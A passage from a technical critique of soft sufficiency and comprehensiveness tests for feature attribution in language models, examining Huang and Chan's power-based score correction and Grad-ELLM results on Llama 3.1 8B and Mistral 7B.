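Adding the two results doesn't cancel this advantage. *Noiser* compares ten attribution methods on six language models by the sum of Soft-NC and Soft-NS, and its own method ranks first for every model on all three tasks. That method may well be the best of the ten, but the sum alone can't show how much of its lead comes from the size of its scores.

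Huang and Chan measured the effect on IMDb film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing sets a token's representation to zero inside the model and measures what happens.

| Attribution | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
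| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

On Soft-NS, random scores beat every real method except Grad-ELLM, the only one that kept a comparable number of words. The evidence that Soft-NC is biased by the number of words removed is much weaker. Random scores removed about four times as many words as the gradient methods but did no better. All the Soft-NC values are close to zero, so none of these removals changed Llama's prediction much, and the experiment could hardly have revealed such a bias.

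### Giving every attribution the same average

Huang and Chan's correction raises each score to a power $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each attribution so that the new average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

The scores lie between 0 and 1, so a power above 1 lowers them and a power below 1 raises them, without changing how the words rank. A numerical search finds $\alpha$, and the soft tests then use the new scores. Huang and Chan repeat this for $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with 15 random draws at each value, and summarise the results by the area under each curve. They call the corrected scores π-Soft-NS, where $\pi$ is the share of the input kept, and π-Soft-NC, where $\pi$ is the share removed.

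Take four words with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.65. For a target of 0.3, $\alpha$ is about 3.24, and the scores become 0.71, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.11. Now compare this attribution, A, with an attribution B whose scores are exactly half as large. Suppose the model is linear and the words contribute to its output in the same proportions as the scores, so A and B describe it equally well. In such a model both soft tests have the same average result, if we ignore the rule that counts negative values as zero:

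| | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.90, 0.60, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| Result on either soft test | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| $\alpha$ for an average of 0.3 | 3.24 | 1.07 |
| Corrected scores | 0.71, 0.19, 0.19, 0.11 | 0.42, 0.27, 0.27, 0.23 |
| Result on either corrected test | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The correction removes most of A's unearned advantage. A must be raised to a higher power than B to reach the same average, and a higher power exaggerates the differences between words. The corrected tests can therefore still score one attribution better than another when the two differ only in scale.

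Scores of exactly 0 are another problem, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. If an attribution gives a third of the words a score of 0, no positive power can raise the average score above two thirds. Some methods routinely produce such scores, including Grad-ELLM, which sets negative contributions to 0 within each layer.

### Results for Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three classification datasets (IMDb, SST-2 and BoolQ) and two text-generation datasets. The table gives the average area under the curve.

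| Attribution | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Gradients | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
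| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Random scores now come last on sufficiency for both models, as they should. On comprehensiveness they still beat attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent for Llama, and plain gradients and gradient × input for Mistral. For Mistral on SST-2, random scores beat every real method. These results don't show that the attributions rank the words badly, because in an ordinary deletion test that Huang and Chan ran on the three classification datasets, every real method beat random scores on average for both models, except ReAGent for Mistral.

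ReAGent does much worse here than in the paper that introduced it, but the correction may not be the only reason. To save computing time, Huang and Chan limited it to 32 rounds of replacing tokens, whereas Zhao and Shan had allowed up to 3,000.

Grad-ELLM's first place on π-Soft-NC is also fragile. For Llama, the average depends heavily on BoolQ, where every method has an area above 1.5, while no area on the other datasets exceeds 0.82. Areas that large are possible only if damaged text often moves the prediction further than an all-zero input does. Carton and colleagues' normalisation has the same small-denominator problem. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls to fourth with an average of 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). For Mistral, its lead over DeepLIFT is only 0.003.

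Grad-ELLM also had the advantage of being tuned. It adds up contributions from several layers of the model. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and, for each dataset and model, kept the setting that did best on the areas under the same two curves. Most of the other methods ran with default settings. The objection to the original soft tests doesn't depend on Grad-ELLM, but the evidence that Grad-ELLM is a better attribution method is weak.

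Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above 0.5. For Llama on SST-2, most did so on π-Soft-NS between 0.5 and 0.65, and some did so on π-Soft-NC from about 0.6. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need a lot of context to do the task, or that the attributions may rank the most important words in the wrong order. The model may also be unable to process a text in which most of the vectors are zero, so that its prediction collapses when too little of the input is kept, regardless of which words remain. If the test also damages the instructions, the model may no longer answer "Positive" or "Negative" as instructed.

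Zeroing a word also changes how much attention the other words receive. Huang and Chan therefore ran a second version of the tests that reuses the attention weights from the intact text, so zeroing changes the content that words pass on but not how much attention each word receives. In this version, Value Zeroing had the highest average π-Soft-NC for Llama, at 0.532, and Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of the nine attributions, at 0.500. For Mistral, Grad-ELLM stayed first.

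### Whole words or parts of vectors

Huang and Chan's equation randomly zeroes whole word vectors, while Zhao and Aletras zero single elements of a vector, so it is unclear how soft the corrected tests are. Huang and Chan describe the number of "kept words", which fits their equation, but their implementation appendix gives only the number of draws, not the shape of the mask.

If Huang and Chan did mask whole vectors, each draw is a hard removal test that uses a randomly chosen rationale and replaces the removed words with zero vectors, which did badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison. Zhao and Aletras's claim that soft tests cope better with unfamiliar inputs would not apply. The test would still take the size of the scores into account, because a word with a score of 0.9 is kept in more draws than a word with 0.6.

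Results from whole-word masking would also vary more between draws. In a 20-word sentence with equal scores and a target of 0.05, about 36% of draws would keep no words. The bias that Huang and Chan describe affects both kinds of masking, because both keep the same expected share of the input.

Their results for random scores allow a partial check. If words are removed entirely and the scores are random, removing 30% of the words leaves the same kind of text as keeping 70%. π-Soft-NC at 0.3 measures how far the prediction moves on such text, as a share of $H_0$, and π-Soft-NS at 0.7 is 1 minus that share, or 0 if the share is above 1. The two should therefore add up to at least 1. The same holds for every such pair, so the areas under the two curves, which run from 0.05 to 0.95, should add up to at least 0.9.

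For Mistral on BoolQ, the areas are 0.403 and 0.312, which add up to only 0.715. On SST-2 they add up to 0.783. The areas don't have to follow this rule when single elements are masked, because the two tests then distribute the masking differently across the words. Huang and Chan's code may therefore mask single elements after all, although some other difference between the two tests could also explain the low totals.
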